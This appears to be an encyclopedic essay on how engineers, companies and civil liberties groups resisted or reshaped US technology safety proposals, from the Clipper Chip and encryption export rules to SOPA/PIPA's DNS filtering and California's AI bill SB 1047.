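# How organized technologist opposition defeats or reshapes technology safety laws

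## How technologists oppose a bill and what can happen to it

Since the early 1990s, engineers, technology companies, investors and civil liberties groups have organized to stop or change government proposals meant to make digital technology safer or easier to control. The best-known American cases are the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the White House announced in 1993; the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) and its Senate counterpart, the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA), which Congress dropped in 2012; several later encryption bills; and SB 1047, a California bill on advanced AI that the governor vetoed in 2024. California, New York and Illinois have since passed narrower AI laws.

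It is uncertain how well the older fights over encryption and SOPA can predict what will happen to the next AI law. Most independent experts took the same side in those fights, but they split over SB 1047. Whether this difference matters depends on whether the opponents' arguments stopped each proposal or it failed simply because American legislatures make any proposal easy to block.

### Where a bill can die

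A veto point is a stage at which a person or body can stop a proposal. Congress has many, and the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes them in order. After a member introduces a bill, the chamber refers it to the committee that covers its subject. The committee's chair decides which bills the committee formally considers. This is the first veto point, because the chair can quietly kill a bill by leaving it off the agenda. If the chair takes up the bill, the committee may hold hearings and then a markup, the meeting at which members amend the text and vote on sending it to the full chamber. A majority can stop the bill there, though committees rarely hold a markup on a bill they expect to fail.

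The next veto point is the floor schedule, which the majority party's leaders largely control in the House. They bring up most bills under a fast procedure that allows 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments but requires a two-thirds vote. Other bills need only a simple majority, after the House adopts a special rule setting the terms of debate.

The Senate gives its individual members far more leverage than the House does. Leaders can bring a bill up quickly only if no senator objects, so a single senator can place a "hold" on it by threatening to object. Senator Ron Wyden placed holds on the Combating Online Infringement and Counterfeits Act (COICA) in 2010 and on its successor, PIPA, in 2011. Leaders can go around a hold, but then they face the filibuster, in which senators prolong debate to prevent a vote. Ending a filibuster takes a motion signed by 16 senators, a wait of two session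 days and the votes of three-fifths of the Senate, usually 60. The Senate can then consider the bill for up to 30 more hours before a final vote, which needs only a simple majority. The floor time this uses up is itself a deterrent to going around a hold.

Both chambers must then pass identical text, and either can refuse the other's version. Once they agree, the president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber but rarely does. If a bill has not become law when the two-year Congress ends, it dies and its sponsor has to start again.

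California's process is similar, with two features that matter for SB 1047. Bills go first to policy committees, whose staff write an analysis before each hearing. The analysis typically lists the organizations for and against the bill, according to the California Energy Commission, so opponents have a reason to register early. Bills that cost money then go to an appropriations committee, which has a "suspense file" for those that would cost at least $150,000 in the Assembly or as little as $50,000 in the Senate. The California Budget & Policy Center, a research group, describes the file as a holding pen. Twice a year the committees announce the fate of hundreds of these bills in rapid succession. A bill they hold is dead for the year, and the chairs typically give no public reason.

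A bill that survives needs 41 of 80 votes to pass the Assembly or 21 of 40 to pass the Senate. The other house then repeats the whole process, and if it changes the text, the first house must vote again.

The second feature is the governor's veto, which lawmakers almost never override. Gavin Newsom vetoed nearly 16% of the 1,200 bills that reached his desk in 2024, according to CalMatters (2025), a California news outlet. Its earlier report, CalMatters (2024), put the number at 189 and found that nearly all of them had passed with more than two-thirds of lawmakers in favor. The same votes could have overridden the vetoes, but lawmakers did not use them that way. Micheli (2024), in *Data on California Veto Overrides*, dates the last override of a bill to July 1979 and of a single budget item to February 1980. Dan Schnur, who teaches politics at Berkeley and elsewhere, told CalMatters that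 lawmakers hold back out of party loyalty and to protect themselves, since an overridden governor tends to veto more bills, especially those of the members responsible.

*Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) gives a general account of why such systems favor people who prefer existing law. Tsebelis uses "veto player" for any person or body that must agree before policy can change. In the federal system these are the House, the Senate and the president. If each player has an ideal policy and prefers whatever lies closer to it, a change can pass only if every player prefers it to existing law. Adding a player either shrinks the set of changes that can pass or leaves it the same. The set stays the same if the new player's ideal lies between those of the existing players, because the new player will also prefer any change that they all prefer to existing law. Tsebelis calls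 such a player "absorbed".

On that logic, a governor whose own party controls both houses should hardly count. California doesn't fit this well, since Democrats control the legislature and the governorship, yet Capitol Weekly's *Some stats on 2025 gubernatorial bill actions* (2025) gives an average veto rate of 15% over the past decade. Tsebelis's theory allows for this, because absorption by party assumes disciplined parties, and American parties are not disciplined. Opponents of a bill can therefore target the governor separately, even after the governor's party has voted for it. Because a bill needs agreement at every stage, opponents need only one refusal and can choose where to seek it.

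### Who counts as a technologist opponent

In technologist opposition, people or firms who build the technology coordinate to resist a proposal, with or without civil society allies. This overlaps with ordinary industry lobbying, in which companies defend their revenue, usually through hired representatives, as the film and recording industries did when they lobbied for SOPA. Technologists instead base their authority on knowing how the system works, and they argue that the proposal will fail or break something. Companies make that argument too, and it is hardest to assess when the technical objection would also save the company money.

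Organized opposition also differs from expert advice. In 1993, the White House sought advice on the Clipper Chip by offering outside experts access to its secret algorithm so that they could assess it and publish their findings, which could have been favorable or unfavorable. In December 2011, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties group, organized and published a letter to Congress from 83 internet engineers opposing SOPA and PIPA. In its appeal to a mailing list of network operators, *EFF call for signatures from Internet engineers against censorship* (2011), EFF asked each signer for one line on which part of the internet they had helped to build, and set a deadline of midnight on Wednesday. The signers were real experts, and there is no reason to doubt their sincerity, but the letter gave engineers who thought the bills harmless no way to say so. A long list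 of signers therefore reflects organizing as well as opinion, which matters wherever experts disagree.

Mass protest draws on people who use the technology but don't build it. On January 18, 2012, Wikipedia, Reddit and thousands of other sites went dark to protest two bills, SOPA and PIPA, and millions of people contacted Congress or signed petitions. In *Social Mobilization and the Networked Public Sphere*, Benkler, Roberts and colleagues (2013) traced the debate through 9,757 online stories and found that it had involved only a modest number of committed people and organizations for more than a year before the surge. Technologists opposed the bills well before the wider public joined them. The fights over Clipper and SB 1047 never drew a protest of that size.

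The technologists also don't all want the same thing. Independent engineers and academics mostly want the system to keep working as designed, and they stake their professional reputations on saying that the bill would prevent this. Some are more independent than others. Vint Cerf, who co-designed the internet's basic protocols and was by then a Google executive, signed the 2011 letter "as private citizen", as did engineers from Twitter and Juniper Networks.

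Platform companies, which run the services that a law would regulate, want less liability and no duty to redesign their products. *Internet architects oppose US online piracy bills* (2011) reported that the founders of Google, Twitter and Yahoo had publicly opposed the piracy bills one day before the engineers did. Investors and startups worry more about costs that only large companies can absorb. They may oppose a law that the platforms could accept, or drop their objections once it exempts small firms.

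Civil liberties groups want limits on government power over speech and private communication, and they would object to a surveillance rule even if compliance were free. They also do much of the organizing. When the government asked for comments on the Clipper standard, it received 298 from industry and individuals, 225 of which EFF had collected and forwarded.

Because these aims differ, a government can try to split the coalition by satisfying part of it. In December 1993 the Digital Privacy and Security Working Group, which joined companies with advocacy groups, wrote to the White House that Clipper could go ahead only if its use stayed completely voluntary and the government lifted export limits on mass-market encryption. Lifting the limits would have opened foreign markets to the companies and, in the privacy advocates' view, let people choose their own encryption. Some press reports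 described the group's letter as a deal, but McCandlish (1993), who circulated it from EFF, denied that it was one.

### What can happen to the proposal

A proposal that meets organized opposition can end in five ways.

- Defeated: its sponsors give up, and nothing with the same central mechanism becomes law. Congress shelved SOPA and PIPA in January 2012 and passed no comparable site-blocking law for more than a decade.
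- Postponed: it stalls and comes back in similar form. COICA stalled in late 2010 and returned as PIPA in May 2011.
- Rewritten before passage: legislators change the text to meet objections and then pass it. California's legislature did this with SB 1047 in August 2024.
- Replaced by a narrower law: the original fails, and a later law takes over part of its aim. California's SB 53 of 2025 makes large AI developers publish safety frameworks, their accounts of how they assess and limit catastrophic risks.
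- Passed but not enforced, or later revived: the vote turns out not to settle the matter. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 includes a power to order the scanning of private messages, which ministers said the regulator would use only once it was technically feasible. In the other direction, parts of SB 1047 returned to the agenda after the AI incidents of 2026.

One bill can go through several of these outcomes, and SB 1047 alone supplies three of the examples. Nobody can tell a defeat from a postponement on the day it happens. COICA, for example, looked dead in January 2011 but had only been postponed.

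### Two awkward cases

The Clipper Chip was an executive program, not a bill. It used key escrow, which stores copies of encryption keys so that the government can decrypt messages when it has legal authority. The White House presented the program as voluntary in *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) and, in *Presidential Decision Directives* (1993), told the attorney general to buy the devices with money from forfeited assets. The Commerce Secretary approved the technology as a federal standard in February 1994. In its notice, *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) acknowledged that nearly all the comments from industry and individuals opposed the standard.

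The opponents therefore had no committee chair or senator to win over, and they lost the one formal decision. Their resistance still fits the definition, which requires a proposal, not a bill. Many of them also feared that a mandate would follow. Five industry organizations and 200 individuals asked for guarantees that the standard was not a first step toward banning other encryption. The closest match for the outcome is "passed but not enforced", although a voluntary standard leaves nothing to enforce. The standard needed buyers, and Route Fifty's *NIST retires security standards* (2015) reports that the system "never caught on in the private sector". NIST withdrew the standard in October 2015, and the only comment it received supported the withdrawal. Buyers might have ignored the chip even without a campaign, since four industry organizations and 17 individuals had already commented that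 it met no user need.

SOPA raises a different doubt, since its sponsors wanted to protect copyright holders and did not present it as a safety law. Its opponents made the safety argument. Both piracy bills originally relied on DNS filtering, which blocks a website by stopping the internet's address system from returning its true address, and the 83 engineers warned that censoring this infrastructure would "inevitably cause network errors and security problems". SOPA belongs among the cases because of that argument, but it is weaker evidence than its fame suggests of how legislators treat a bill whose sponsors invoke public safety.

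The cases are easier to tell apart by whose safety was at stake than by their legal form. The White House said that Clipper would protect the public from terrorists, drug dealers and other criminals, while opponents defended the security of everyone who used encryption. In the SOPA debate, only the opponents had a substantial safety claim. SB 1047's sponsors spoke of protecting the public from catastrophic misuse or failure of AI, while its opponents spoke mainly of innovation and open research, though some argued that openness makes AI safer. Legislators could therefore more easily see voting against SOPA as cautious than voting against SB 1047.

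### Why famous defeats mislead

Anyone who studies only celebrated victories will overrate the victors' methods. Most bills fail with no organized opposition at all. LegiScan, a bill tracker, lists 19,315 measures introduced and 275 completed for the 2023–2024 Congress in *US Congress Legislature*. The first number appears to include resolutions that could never have become law, but passage would still be rare after any plausible correction. In California too, only a fraction of bills ever reach a floor vote, according to the California State Capitol Museum's *Life Cycle of a Bill*. A bill's failure after engineers wrote a letter against it is therefore weak evidence that the letter defeated it.

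SB 1047 and PIPA are more fairly compared with bills that got equally far. About 85% of the bills that reach California's governor become law, so the veto of SB 1047 does call for an explanation. So does the collapse of PIPA, which had bipartisan sponsors and the support of the US Chamber of Commerce.

The record is also skewed the other way, because opponents who persuade a committee chair in private can defeat a bill with little public notice, and the suspense file hides the reasons for hundreds of decisions a year. Failed campaigns are easy to forget too. Benkler and colleagues warned against generalizing even from their own case, because the subject fascinated people with technical skills, who only had to block one bill in what they called a "veto-rich environment".

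| Date | Proposal | Main opponents | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993–1994 | Clipper Chip and its federal standard | Cryptographers, computer companies, civil liberties groups | Commerce Secretary approved it; private buyers stayed away |
| 2010 | COICA | Internet engineers, civil liberties groups | Postponed; returned as PIPA |
| 2011–2012 | SOPA and PIPA | Engineers, platforms, investors, civil liberties groups, then millions of users | Defeated |
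| Since 2014 | Bills on police access to encrypted data or the scanning of messages | Cryptographers, platforms, civil liberties groups | Mostly stalled in Congress; sponsors reintroduced several |
| 2024 | SB 1047 | AI companies, investors, startups, some academics | Legislature amended and passed it; governor vetoed it |
| Since 2025 | Narrower AI laws in California, New York and Illinois | Some AI companies and investors | Became law |

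## The Clipper Chip and the argument from technical failure

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that plugged into an ordinary telephone and scrambled calls between people who each had one. It cost $1,295, according to the technology news site Gizmodo, and AT&T offered it to business executives. Federal officials expected criminals to buy it too. They persuaded AT&T to replace its encryption with a chip whose encryption the government could unlock, and on April 16, 1993, the White House announced the chip as Clipper.

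The idea of key escrow was older than AT&T's product. NIST (1994) told a Senate subcommittee that key escrow had taken about five years to develop. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, developed it to meet the needs of law enforcement.

### How the chip worked

An encrypted call depends on a key, a secret number that both telephones use to scramble and unscramble the sound. Clipper telephones could use a new key for every call. Each chip also had a permanent key, which the user never learned. Along with the sound, the chip sent a copy of the call's key, encrypted with the chip's permanent key, and the chip's serial number, encrypted with a key that all the chips shared.

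The White House's *Public Encryption Management* (1993) describes how police would decrypt a Clipper call. They would first get legal authority for a wiretap, normally a court order, and record the scrambled call. Using the key shared by all Clipper chips, they would read the chip's serial number. They would then take the number and the order to two custodians, each holding half of that chip's permanent key. Each half was a random number that was useless alone. Police would combine the halves, use the resulting permanent key to decrypt the key for that call, and then decrypt the call itself.

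In April 1993 the administration had not yet picked the custodians. The following February, the White House's *Statement of the Press Secretary* (1994) named NIST, part of the Commerce Department, and a division of the Treasury. NIST expected the escrow system to cost $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run. Both custodians were in the executive branch, as was the FBI, and some commenters said the government could not act as an independent keyholder.

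The chip encrypted calls with Skipjack, a cipher that the NSA had designed and kept secret. Skipjack's keys were 80 bits long, compared with 56 bits for the government's public cipher, the Data Encryption Standard (DES). Each added bit doubles the number of possible keys, so Skipjack had 2 to the power of 24, or about 16 million, times as many as DES. John Podesta, the White House staff secretary, gave that figure in July 1993 when he replied to 114 questions from the Digital Privacy and Security Working Group. In theory, Clipper protected callers from everyone except the government better than most products then on sale.

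Using Clipper was voluntary, but the administration hoped to make it common by buying it in bulk. Officials had planned to buy 9,000 of AT&T's devices at about $1,000 each. Podesta reasoned that private citizens had often bought secure products that existed because of government purchases and standards, so it made little sense for the government to spend its money spreading encryption that police could not read.

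Officials were vaguer about what they would do if the public bought other encryption. In April 1993 the White House called legal limits on it "a fundamental policy question" for a later review. By July, Podesta was ruling out new legislation. But *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, a study by Jarvis and Martin from Royal Holloway, University of London, quotes a classified 1992 report in which the FBI argued for prohibiting any cryptography that police could not decrypt in real time. Opponents therefore had some reason to fear a mandate, despite the White House's promises.

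### Four premises and the replies to them

Many opponents objected on principle to the government holding citizens' keys, and EFF called key escrow "key surrender". The same people often argued that the scheme would fail even if its purpose was legitimate. This argument from technical failure has four premises: stored keys would give attackers a new target, criminals would use other products, nobody could trust a secret design, and foreign buyers would refuse the chip.

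The point about stored keys came from, among others, Whitfield Diffie, who had published the idea of public-key cryptography with Martin Hellman in 1976. Their invention let two strangers communicate securely without relying on a third party to guard a key. In *Doomed to Repeat History?*, Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015) report Diffie's complaint that escrow brought the third party back. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (1998), a group of eleven that included Diffie, made the argument in full in *The Risks Of "Key Recovery," "Key Escrow," And "Trusted Third-Party" Encryption*, first published the year before. An escrow system has to guard an extremely sensitive collection of keys for years, which conflicts with having to hand keys to police at any hour, quickly and without telling their owners. A company that wants a spare key can keep it in a bank's safe deposit box, but that would be too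 slow for an agency that wants to listen to a call in progress.

Podesta's answer was to split each key in half and limit what each custodian knew. A thief would need both halves, which the custodians would store in encrypted form. The databases would list serial numbers but no names, and police would lose their copy of a key when their authority to use it expired. This protects fairly well against one corrupt clerk. Abelson and colleagues replied to the general approach that the risk came from what governments were asking for, so no arrangement of databases would remove it. They also claimed less than their report's reputation suggests. They granted that small recovery systems work, left policymakers to weigh the benefits, and said the burden of proof lay with the advocates. No recovery system ever ran on the scale they were worried about, so their prediction went untested.

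The second premise was that criminals would use other encryption instead. Senator Patrick Leahy doubted that any sophisticated criminal would choose "the one code endorsed by the U.S. Government" when others were for sale. Criminals could also use Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free encryption program that Philip Zimmermann had released in 1991. In June 1993, a software trade association counted 143 foreign encryption products and 133 American ones on the world market.

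Podesta conceded much of this. He said some people would buy other products or encrypt a call twice, but the vast majority would take Clipper because it was easy to use and easy to find. Stewart Baker, then the NSA's general counsel, later told Jarvis and Martin that the agency had never worried much about amateurs, whose programs would contain mistakes it could exploit. He said it would gladly have left them alone in return for a guarantee that no company earning over $10 million a year would write encryption software. So the government was aiming at the mass market, and for that purpose it didn't matter if a few careful criminals avoided Clipper. This reply is weak because it depends on nearly everyone buying Clipper, which the government had promised not to require.

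Secrecy troubled cryptographers because they normally trust a cipher only after outsiders have publicly tried to break it. NIST answered that publishing Skipjack would defeat the purpose of escrow, since anyone could then build the cipher without it. The administration instead showed the design to five outside experts, led by Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University. They saw no significant risk of a shortcut for breaking Skipjack, and estimated that the cost of breaking it by brute force would take 36 years to fall to the cost of breaking DES at the time.

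The experts had vouched for the cipher, but callers and police depended on the whole system. In mid-1994 Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, reported a flaw that let people use the chip's encryption without giving the government access. An administration official told Meeks (1994), in *Jacking in from the "Where's Middle Ground?" Port*, that the NSA "lost a lot of ground and credibility" with the news. On July 20 Vice President Al Gore wrote to Representative Maria Cantwell that Clipper would be used only for telephones. For computers, the administration would look for a system that did not rely on a classified cipher.

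Kehl and her co-authors probably give Blaze's finding too much credit when they call it the "final death blow" for the chip. Cantwell, whose district included Microsoft, was bargaining with the administration over an export bill that summer, so Gore had another reason to make concessions. Blaze told Gizmodo in 2023 that the government could have fixed the flaw and that Clipper "was sorta killed for the wrong reasons". He thought Clipper was a bad idea because of its secret cipher and stored keys. The finding hurt Clipper by undermining officials who had been asking the public to trust a design it could not inspect.

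The premise about foreign buyers was more a sales forecast than a technical claim. Cantwell argued that customers abroad would refuse any product with a built-in way for American agents to listen. In February 1994 the administration responded by letting firms export Clipper products to most countries, while keeping its limits on the most sophisticated encryption. That removed a legal obstacle but gave foreign companies no reason to want a telephone that the American government could tap. Baker later thought that firms could have solved the problem by, for example, selling the product in Turkey and keeping the Turkish keys there, under Turkish court orders. By Baker's account, nobody looked closely at the industry's claim, and the NSA could not credibly dispute it because "Nobody relies on [the] NSA for market studies".

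Even if all four premises are true, they show only that key escrow would catch few criminals and have serious drawbacks. A government that valued wiretaps enough could accept those drawbacks. Jarvis and Martin make a similar point about the purely technical criticisms. They argue that officials cared less about whether escrow created a weakness than about whether the weakness was worth accepting.

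### Who opposed it, and who bought it

In January 1994 more than three dozen cryptographers, security experts and privacy advocates asked the administration to drop Clipper. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, an advocacy group founded in 1981, organized their letter. The signers included Diffie, Hellman, Zimmermann and Ronald Rivest, a co-inventor of the RSA encryption method. Denning, the best-known academic on the other side, spent much of 1994 debating critics online and in print. Officials could quote her, but her support wasn't enough for them to plausibly say that the field was divided.

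Earlier, in the spring of 1993, 26 of the largest computer companies had come out against the plan through their trade association, criticizing its economics. AT&T was among them, although it was the only company building a Clipper product. The Cypherpunks, a loose group of programmers and privacy activists who organized by mailing list, planned boycotts of AT&T for its part in the program.

One electronic petition from digital rights groups gathered more than 50,000 signatures, which Kehl and colleagues call unprecedented for the time. In a CNN/Time poll of March 1994, 80% of Americans opposed the chip, though few respondents can have known much about key escrow. Of the 320 comments that NIST received on the proposed standard, only two were favorable. NIST counted the objections in its notice approving the standard, and they were spread unevenly across the four premises.

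| Objection in the comments to NIST | Industry organizations (of 22) | Individuals (of 276) |
|---|---|---|
| The government had not announced the details of the escrow system | 19 | 213 |
| The cipher is secret | 15 | 193 |
| The system may infringe individual rights | 10 | 199 |
| A standard is premature before encryption policy is settled | 8 | 181 |
| Other countries will not accept a secret cipher | 2 | 7 |
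| Criminals are unlikely to use it | 1 | 20 |

The individuals' column mostly reflects EFF's organizing, since over 80% of the responses from industry and individuals repeated its points. The industry column is more informative, and the secrecy of the scheme ranked first there too. Hardly anyone mentioned foreign buyers' dislike of a secret cipher, though some commenters raised the competitiveness of American software firms more generally. The export argument later influenced officials far more than its place in this table suggests.

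Kehl and colleagues say that politicians from both parties joined the campaign, but the five they name at this stage (Leahy, Cantwell, Senator John Kerry and Representatives Sam Gejdenson and Ed Markey) were all Democrats, like the president. Republicans such as Senators Conrad Burns and John Ashcroft became prominent after 1994, when the dispute had turned to software and exports.

No company except AT&T built a commercial product around Clipper. Blaze writes in a note to a photograph of the device, *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*, that the government ended up as the only major customer and that most of its units sat unopened in storage for over ten years. The escrow feature and a price of more than $1,000 put buyers off.

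### Exports, where existing law favored the government

After Clipper failed to sell, the administration kept pursuing key escrow, and its export rules gave it more leverage. Until 1996 the United States classed encryption as a munition, and the State Department usually refused to license exports of software with keys longer than 40 bits. EFF maintained that the government had set the limit at what the NSA could crack. The rules did not cover domestic sales, but many firms found it too expensive to maintain two versions of a product, so Americans often got the weaker version too.

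Selling strong encryption abroad was harder for the technologists than defeating Clipper, because they needed somebody in government to change a rule, whereas with Clipper they needed only to persuade people not to buy it. Jim Dempsey, who worked for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group with industry funding, told Jarvis and Martin that inertia in the 1990s favored the government.

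In 1995 the administration offered to allow exports of encryption with keys of up to 64 bits if government-certified private agents held copies of the keys. Burns called a later version "a swing and a miss". In October 1996 Gore offered to let firms export 56-bit encryption for two years if they committed to building "key recovery", the new name for escrow, into future products. Their licenses would last six months at a time, and a firm that made no progress could lose its license.

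Eleven companies, including Apple, IBM and the encryption firm RSA, then formed a Key Recovery Alliance, which grew to more than fifty members. For a while the administration seemed to have split the coalition. But RSA's chief executive, Jim Bidzos, kept attacking the policy from inside the alliance. In September 1997 he told the *New York Times* that key recovery was like giving the government the keys to people's personal and professional lives. He later recalled that some members had wanted to help and others had not wanted to say no. It is unknown whether the companies ever intended to deliver key recovery.

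Meanwhile three people sued over the right to publish code. Phil Karn, an engineer, wanted to export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier. The State Department allowed him to export the book but classed a disk containing the same code as a defense article. A federal judge in Washington dismissed Karn's case in March 1996, calling the matter a political question. Daniel Bernstein, a Berkeley graduate student backed by EFF, sued in California, where Judge Marilyn Patel ruled that source code is speech and that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint because they made people get permission before publishing. In November 1996 President Clinton moved civilian encryption from the State Department's rules to the Commerce Department's. Patel struck down the new rules too, but the government won a stay while it appealed. The third plaintiff, the law professor Peter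 Junger, wanted to teach a simple encryption program to classes that included foreign students. Bernstein's and Junger's cases ended long after the administration had abandoned key escrow.

In Congress, Representative Bob Goodlatte introduced the Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act in March 1996, and supporters brought back several versions over the next few years. The bill would have barred mandatory key escrow and lifted most export limits. It eventually had 258 sponsors in the House, a clear majority of the 435 members, though short of the 290 votes needed to override a veto if everyone voted. Neither the SAFE Act nor the bills that took the FBI's side became law. Veto points protect existing rules, which usually helped the technologists but in this case helped preserve the export limits they opposed.

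The executive branch made the change after outside opinion had turned. In 1996 the National Research Council, in a study requested by Congress, recommended that no law bar any form of encryption within the United States. It wanted export controls relaxed but not eliminated. The following year the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) declined to endorse key escrow, although France had supported the American position. The European Commission rejected key escrow outright that October. A rough 1998 estimate by the Economic Strategy Institute put the cost of the export rules at between $35 billion and $95 billion over five years.

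In September 1998 the administration dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products. A year later it announced that it would lift nearly all limits on exporting retail encryption, regardless of key length. The Commerce Department published the new rules in January 2000. Some restrictions remained in place, including those on sales to foreign governments and sanctioned countries.

### Which cause mattered most

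Jarvis and Martin tried to find out why the administration dropped key escrow, a change they date to late 1997. They asked 55 people for interviews, and the eleven who agreed included officials, industry representatives, activists and academics. They then weighed the four explanations from the earlier literature.

The first was the spread of cryptography outside government, symbolized by PGP. Most interviewees thought it mattered little to policymakers. PGP was too hard for ordinary people to use, and Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the administration's interagency committee on encryption, called it "background noise".

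The witnesses disagreed more about the role of litigation. McConnell said that the papers sent to the president never mentioned the three court cases as material. Richard George, a technical director at the NSA, thought the rulings and public anger about privacy were the main reasons for the decision. Jarvis and Martin side with McConnell, reasonably, since the committee was closer to the decision. But they also point out that the Justice Department reviewed those papers and may have preferred to keep the cases out of them.

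In a 2003 study, Pednekar-Magal and Shields stressed conflict between Congress and the White House. They argued that Clinton's officials retreated because Congress would otherwise have passed the SAFE bill and forced them to. But the people Jarvis and Martin interviewed gave Congress little weight, and the bill was never certain to pass.

That left lost exports, which Jarvis and Martin conclude were most likely the deciding cause. McConnell called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor", and Denning, who had defended Clipper, also ranked it highest. William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, recalled the related argument that if foreigners were going to buy encryption anyway, Washington was better off if they bought an American product than an Israeli, Russian or French one it knew nothing about. Reinsch said that officials found it easier to decide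 how to control the product once they understood this, but that the FBI director never did.

The study can't settle this because it relies on eleven volunteers recalling events from more than twenty years earlier, and several of them had reputations to protect. The four causes also overlap. McConnell said that industry had been very effective in Congress, so some of what looks like commercial pressure on the White House probably came through the bills that the study plays down. And foreign customers distrusted escrowed products for a technical reason, which was that somebody else would hold a key.

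Still, the study's main finding is persuasive for the escrow policy, though less so for the chip, which had failed commercially years before. The technical argument did not make officials retreat on its own. According to Dempsey, the cryptographers' 1997 report stopped the government from saying "we know what we're doing. Trust us." Without that claim, officials had little answer to companies' warnings of lost sales. Baker, who had been on the losing side, concluded that Silicon Valley and the privacy groups usually win when they work together, and that privacy groups are much weaker without industry.

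### CALEA, a bargain in the same years

In 1994, Congress passed a second surveillance proposal from the same period, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA). Telephone companies were moving from analog to digital networks, and the FBI feared that its wiretaps would stop working. CALEA required carriers to keep their networks open to lawful interception.

Legislators rewrote CALEA before passage, after civil liberties groups fought the bill hard and then negotiated. The groups obtained stronger privacy protections in an existing law on electronic communications, and an exemption for encryption. Under CALEA, a carrier "shall not be responsible for decrypting" what a customer has encrypted, unless the carrier supplied the encryption and holds the information needed to decrypt it. According to the legislative history, a carrier may offer encryption for which it keeps no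 key.

CALEA probably fared differently from Clipper because the FBI could exempt encryption and still get most of what it wanted from the law, which was access to the telephone network. The same exemption would have defeated Clipper's whole purpose, which was access to encrypted calls. CALEA was also a bill that opponents could amend, and it bound carriers serving domestic customers, so the warning about lost exports had much less force.

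In the bargain, privacy groups accepted a permanent duty on carriers to make wiretaps possible, while the FBI accepted that some of the calls it intercepted would be unreadable. Since 2014, FBI directors have pressed for a way around encryption that even companies cannot undo.

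## SOPA, PIPA and the argument from harm to bystanders

In 2011, the members of Congress who had opposed key escrow in the 1990s split over SOPA and PIPA. Senator Patrick Leahy, a critic of the Clipper Chip, introduced PIPA that May. Bob Goodlatte, who had tried to lift the export limits on encryption, was among the first sponsors of SOPA in the House in October. Maria Cantwell, by then a senator, worked to stop PIPA. The dispute now concerned copyright, and the film and music industries had supporters in both parties.

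### What the bills would have required

The industries wanted a way to reach pirate websites abroad. As Yeh (2012) explained in *Online Copyright Infringement and Counterfeiting*, a briefing for Congress, federal agents could already get a warrant to seize the domain name of a site that broke criminal copyright or trademark law. They seized 350 domain names between June 2010 and November 2011, but could seize only those registered in the United States. A site registered and run abroad could keep serving Americans while its owners stayed out of reach of American courts.

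Estimates of the damage from online infringement were uncertain. A study that NBC Universal commissioned estimated that nearly 24% of all internet traffic was infringing, but the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, warned that the economic effect was hard to measure.

Both bills targeted foreign sites through the American firms those sites need to find visitors and earn money. The attorney general or a copyright owner would sue the site's owner, or the domain name if nobody could find the owner. If the judge issued an order, the plaintiff could serve it on those firms.

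| Firm | What an order would have required | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Internet providers | Stop customers from reaching the site, mainly by DNS filtering | Attorney general |
| Search engines | Remove or disable links to the site | Attorney general |
| Payment firms | Stop payments from American customers | Attorney general or rights holder |
| Advertising services | Stop supplying ads to the site | Attorney general or rights holder |

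SOPA was harsher than PIPA. The original version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Stop Online Piracy Act* (2011), generally gave firms five days to obey a court order. A rights holder could also skip the court and write directly to payment and advertising firms, which would have five days to cut off a site unless its owner sent a counter-notice. This part of the bill applied to both American and foreign sites, including those that merely "facilitate" infringement and those whose operators deliberately avoided finding out what their users were doing. The attorney general could sue anyone who knowingly offered a tool designed to get around the blocks.

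### How DNS filtering works

Computers on the internet find each other by numbers, such as 156.33.195.33, but people use names, such as senate.gov. The domain name system (DNS) translates one into the other. A lookup for example.com normally goes like this:

1. The user's computer asks a nearby "recursive" server, which the user's internet provider usually runs.
2. If that server has no stored copy of the answer, it asks a root server, which directs it to the servers for names ending in .com.
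3. A .com server directs it to the "authoritative" server for example.com, which the site's owner usually controls.
4. The authoritative server gives the number, the recursive server passes it back, and the user's computer connects to the site.

A filter changes the answer that the recursive server returns to the user. American courts could not enforce orders against the foreign site or its authoritative server, so PIPA would have ordered American providers to withhold the site's real IP address and send the user to a notice written by the attorney general.

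In May 2011, *Security and Other Technical Concerns Raised by the DNS Filtering Requirements* (Crocker, Dagon and colleagues, 2011) explained what was wrong with DNS filtering. Its five authors had designed, run or studied the system. Steve Crocker had helped to define the first protocols of the Arpanet, the internet's forerunner. Dan Kaminsky had found a critical flaw in DNS and led the effort to repair it. The other three were David Dagon, Danny McPherson and Paul Vixie.

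Their main objection concerned DNS Security Extensions (DNSSEC). In ordinary DNS, a computer has no reliable way to tell a true answer from a forged one, so an attacker who can insert a false address can send a bank's customers to a fake site. DNSSEC prevents this by having the owner of a domain name digitally sign its records with a secret key, and the user's software checks the signature. Only the Senate's staff, for example, can sign records for senate.gov.

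Suppose a court orders a provider to block example.com and show the attorney general's notice. The provider's server has to replace the site's number with the notice's. It doesn't have the owner's key, so it can't sign the replacement, and software that checks signatures will reject the answer just as it would reject an attacker's.

The provider could instead give no answer, but then the software can't tell whether the cause is a court order, a broken server or an attack. If its makers let it accept unsigned answers whenever a signed lookup fails, an attacker can cause a failure and then send a forged answer, which engineers call a downgrade attack.

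The reasoning was sound, but in 2011 it applied mostly to software that people did not yet use. Crocker and colleagues acknowledged that few applications checked DNSSEC signatures, and the DNS root had supported them for less than a year. The filtering rule threatened a long-term security project that the Clinton, Bush and Obama administrations had all backed.

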